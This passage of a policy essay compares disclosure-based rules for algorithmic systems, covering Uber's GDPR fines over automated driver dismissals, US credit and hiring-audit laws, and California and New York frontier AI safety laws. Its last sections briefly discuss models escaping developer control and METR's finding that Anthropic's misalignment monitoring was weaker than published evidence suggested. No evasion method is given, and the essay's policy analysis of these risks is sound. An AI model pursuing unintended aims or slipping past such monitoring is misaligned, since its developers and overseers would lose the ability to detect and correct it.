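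The CNIL says that LDH supplemented its complaint in 2021. The British dismissal case was several months old by then and may have influenced what LDH added. If it did, the drivers' lawsuit helped, rather than any explanation from Uber.

The French drivers' own requests for data are more likely to have mattered. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from companies, assisted them, and Sterling reports that this eventually led to the Dutch investigation. In its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), the association presents the fine as the result of its work and says that its research revealed the automated deactivations. But it has an obvious interest in taking the credit, and it dates the complaint to 2019, while both regulators say 2020.

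LDH, which filed the complaint, gives a different account. Its *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) says LDH went to the CNIL because Uber had made the data very hard to obtain and interpret. The summaries of the 2026 decision published by the CNIL and the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, do not mention any evidence drivers obtained through access requests.

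The right of access probably helped because Uber obstructed it. Drivers asked for their data, got too little and complained, and a regulator with powers of investigation then established what the drivers could not. This somewhat supports the defenders of explanation rights, since the right gave scattered drivers something definite to complain about together. But it is poor evidence that explanations themselves lead to enforcement, because these drivers apparently never got good ones, and a driver can complain about being locked out of the app without understanding the algorithm.

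### What the drivers gained

Most drivers have received no money from these cases. If Uber pays the 825 million euros, the money will go to the Dutch state. The largest sum a court has awarded to drivers is 584,000 euros in penalties for two of them, for withholding an explanation, not for dismissing them. LDH's lawyer said in 2024 that the French drivers were considering a group claim for compensation, and in August 2026 the founder of PersonalData.IO said that one was in preparation. The only court order to reinstate drivers was the default judgment of 2021.

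Uber's practice has changed more. The Dutch authority says the violations have stopped, and its 2024 decision already described excluding drivers for an average rating below 4.5 out of 5 as a past practice. The period covered by the fine ended in 2022, after the investigation had begun but before the Court of Appeal's ruling and the first of the three fines. Pressure from the investigation could explain that timing, but the authority does not explain in its published findings why Uber changed its practice.

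### Will the ban on automated decisions survive?

The rule behind the fine may soon become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other laws. It is separate from the amendment that has already postponed parts of the AI Act. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November 2026. To become law, it needs approval from both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

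One of the changes concerns Article 22's exception for decisions necessary for a contract. At present, a company's claim that it needed to automate a decision is weaker if a human could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, a human alternative alone would no longer defeat the claim.

The European Trade Union Institute, a research body, applied the proposal to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola. It concluded Uber could argue that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection, even if staff could have done the job. The contract exception would still let drivers ask for a human to intervene afterwards. But the Dutch authority objected that no human had looked at the decisions first, and a driver who is locked out earns nothing through Uber while he waits for a review.

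The other change would let organisations refuse more access requests. An employer could reject a request by arguing that the worker wanted the data for something other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The French drivers want their data largely for such a dispute. LDH says they need it to prove in the labour courts that they are Uber's employees. Aida Ponce Del Castillo, who co-wrote the institute's study, warns that a worker could be "right about unlawful surveillance and still be unable to prove it".

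noyb made the same objection when the Commission published the proposal, giving the example of an employee who requests a record of hours worked in a dispute over unpaid wages. More than 100 civil society organisations called the package "an attempt to covertly dismantle Europe's strongest protections" in a letter on noyb's website.

The Commission defends the package as a simplification that will make European companies more competitive, and estimates it could save up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. Some workers no doubt use access requests mainly as leverage against an employer. But the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, so it has not weighed those savings against what workers would lose.

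The proposal would weaken both the limit on automated decisions and the right of access, so it does not fit the charge that disclosure replaces substantive rules. The UK has come closer to what the critics describe. Since February 2026, its Articles 22A to 22D have allowed most solely automated decisions, as long as organisations tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. British drivers who sued Uber under these rules would mostly have to argue that its safeguards were inadequate, rather than that software should not have dismissed them.

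The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, may come to matter more than Article 22 for drivers in the EU. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, and it entitles the worker to an explanation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. While the directive was still a proposal, James Farrar, the ADCU's general secretary, predicted that it would be "a pointless paper tiger" unless governments became serious about enforcement.

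## US disclosure laws: credit refusals, hiring audits and frontier AI safety plans

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, and its lawmakers rely heavily on disclosure. Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025), in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, read 129 AI laws and bills, 116 of them American, and found that legislators treat transparency as a central way of reducing harm. The review did not cover whether transparency works, and the evidence on that differs considerably between lending, hiring and the most powerful AI models.

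### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice giving the reasons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials Involving Artificial Intelligence*, these must be the specific and principal reasons for the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes this duty and also bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other characteristics. An applicant whose notice does not fit her finances can therefore suspect an illegal reason and sue under the same statute.

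In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued a circular telling lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. A second circular, CFPB (2023), said lenders could not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form unless it accurately described why the model had refused the applicant. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The statute has not changed, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, but they no longer have official guidance on what that means for an AI model.

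The ban on discrimination has been weakened more. The bureau's Regulation B, which implements the statute, used to refer to an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law unintentionally by using a neutral-looking criterion that harmed one group much more than others and had no adequate business justification. In April 2026 the bureau deleted the test and declared that the statute does not provide for it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau had never taken this position in nearly 50 years, and that it adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

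Intentional discrimination remains illegal. But on the bureau's reading, the invented lender that deducts 80 points for a flagged postcode could now fully explain the deduction to a refused applicant and still comply with the law, unless it had chosen the postcodes to keep out a protected group.

The courts may still disagree with the revised ECOA rule, which two lawsuits challenge. *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) describes the first. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports the second, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October.

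The notices are decades old and the bureau attacked the effects test directly, so nobody gave up the test in exchange for a notice. Applicants may still end up with an explanation but fewer legal grounds to challenge the decision, as critics of disclosure feared.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or choose whom to promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must test the tool each year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

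The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool under that law. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could be evidence against the employer in a case under those laws.

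That gives employers a good reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined what employers did in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

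The study cannot establish whether the 95% of employers with missing audits were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process, and nobody outside can check that description. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

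Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Companies have a financial reason to hide a bad result, because the fine for not posting can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination suit can cost far more.

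Even the audits that employers publish can miss a problem. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 they found included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. One serious weakness was that many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. It also rejects all 20 applicants who left the question about sex blank. If all 20 were women, the true rate for women is 42 / 120, or 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push tools below the 0.8 line.

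### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints and received very few. When the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

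The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Employers that published nothing are harder to judge, and the department had done little to look for them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and promised better complaint handling and closer reviews. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. A candidate who does not know that software rejected her will not complain, so the improvements may not fix the largest problem.

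### Audit-washing and the reply to it

Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses an audit to make a system look fair although the audit could not establish that it is. Local Law 144 makes this easy. It does not require companies to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although early news reports quoted by Gerchick and colleagues said it did. An employer can truthfully say that its tool has had an independent bias audit even if the audit found an impact ratio of 0.6.

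Still, New York City's law on AI hiring tools has changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had stopped using the tools, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for New York jobs but still did elsewhere. The researchers criticize the law but think its best chance of doing good is to make employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. The effect is real, but it is odd to count it as a success for transparency, since these employers avoided having anything to disclose. It also doesn't show that hiring became fairer, and no law makes employers publish the impact ratio of their human recruiters.

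The defenders could also argue that the audits help enforce existing discrimination law, much as a credit notice does. That argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, the kind an impact ratio would support. Applicants who find the audit can still sue on their own.

Industry lobbying helped to narrow the definition of the tools the law covers, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. This weakened the disclosure law, but it isn't evidence that the city gave up a ban or a minimum ratio in exchange for disclosure. A legislature can require disclosure and also limit what AI may do, as Illinois has. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 its Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions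 and has prohibited using it to discriminate.

### What California requires of frontier developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The worry is that such a model could cause a disaster, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed at such risks.

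The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects the model from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessment. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and submit summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

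SB 53 lets each developer set its own risk thresholds and choose its own safeguards, without limiting how much risk it may take. The developer must then follow its framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty and brings the law closer to a substantive rule. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, and a framework that promises little creates few duties. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face these duties, a far smaller share than Uber's fine.

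Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether a developer's account is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in another Californian law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so questioning the model will not reliably reveal its training data, and it will not show whether the people in the data consented. Safety frameworks are also hard to check. Outside researchers can test a released model for dangerous knowledge, but they cannot see whether the company monitors internal use of the model as carefully as it says.

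### Two bans that lawmakers gave up

With frontier AI there is a record of stricter proposals that failed, which the charge of transparency-washing needs and the hiring case lacks.

California's legislature passed the first of them, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it barred developers from releasing one if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It also required annual independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security", an objection critics usually make to disclosure.

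Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put much of this into SB 53, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. An earlier draft included independent audits from 2030, but the final law omits them.

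California's legislature voted for a ban in SB 1047, but the state ended up with a disclosure law, SB 53. It is less clear that disclosure replaced the ban, since the veto came first and Newsom gave no sign that he would have signed a second SB 1047. Without SB 53, California would probably have had no frontier safety law in 2026.

New York's RAISE Act is a better example for the critics. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and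 to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Disclosure took the place of a ban when Hochul and the legislature removed the ban from a bill that had already passed and kept the disclosure duties. SB 53 made this easier by giving them a respectable model to copy. Hochul could have vetoed the whole bill instead, so the deal may still have been the best its supporters could get.

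### Disclosure as preparation for later rules

Defenders of California's approach say that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write good limits. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, and a court would need evidence of what careful developers do before it could find a developer careless. Frameworks and incident reports could supply that evidence. From 2027, SB 53 requires state agencies to publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to them and to recommend changes to the law's definitions. The first summaries and recommendations are not yet due, so the most direct test of the defenders' argument is still to come.

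In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to a Fortune report that month.

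The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework and its assessment of the model, which is how the defenders predicted disclosure would work. The dispute also shows how weak a standard becomes when the regulated company writes it, because OpenAI defended itself with an ambiguity in its own framework. Under the ban in SB 1047, the question would have been whether the release was unreasonably dangerous.

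METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a more searching review. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

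METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true. Developers can have good reasons to keep such examples secret, since publishing them may help people get round the monitoring. This is an argument for giving an independent reviewer the full version, which SB 53 does not require.

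Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 1047 had already included compulsory audits before any state required frontier developers to publish anything, so the move from published plans to outside checks within a year may not be the progress that defenders promised. New York City's experience suggests that the value of the audits will also depend on what the auditors measure. If they only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer with a lax framework can pass.

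Some developers now want more than disclosure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 for a national transparency standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The power to block training would be a substantive rule, and in one respect stronger than the lost bans, which applied to releasing or using a model once it existed.

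The timing fits the defenders' account, in which disclosure comes first and limits follow. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the models became much more capable in 2026 and frightened the people building them. Amodei's plan is also only a proposal, which Congress would have to pass over opposition. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. Neither New York nor California has yet managed to enact even a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.
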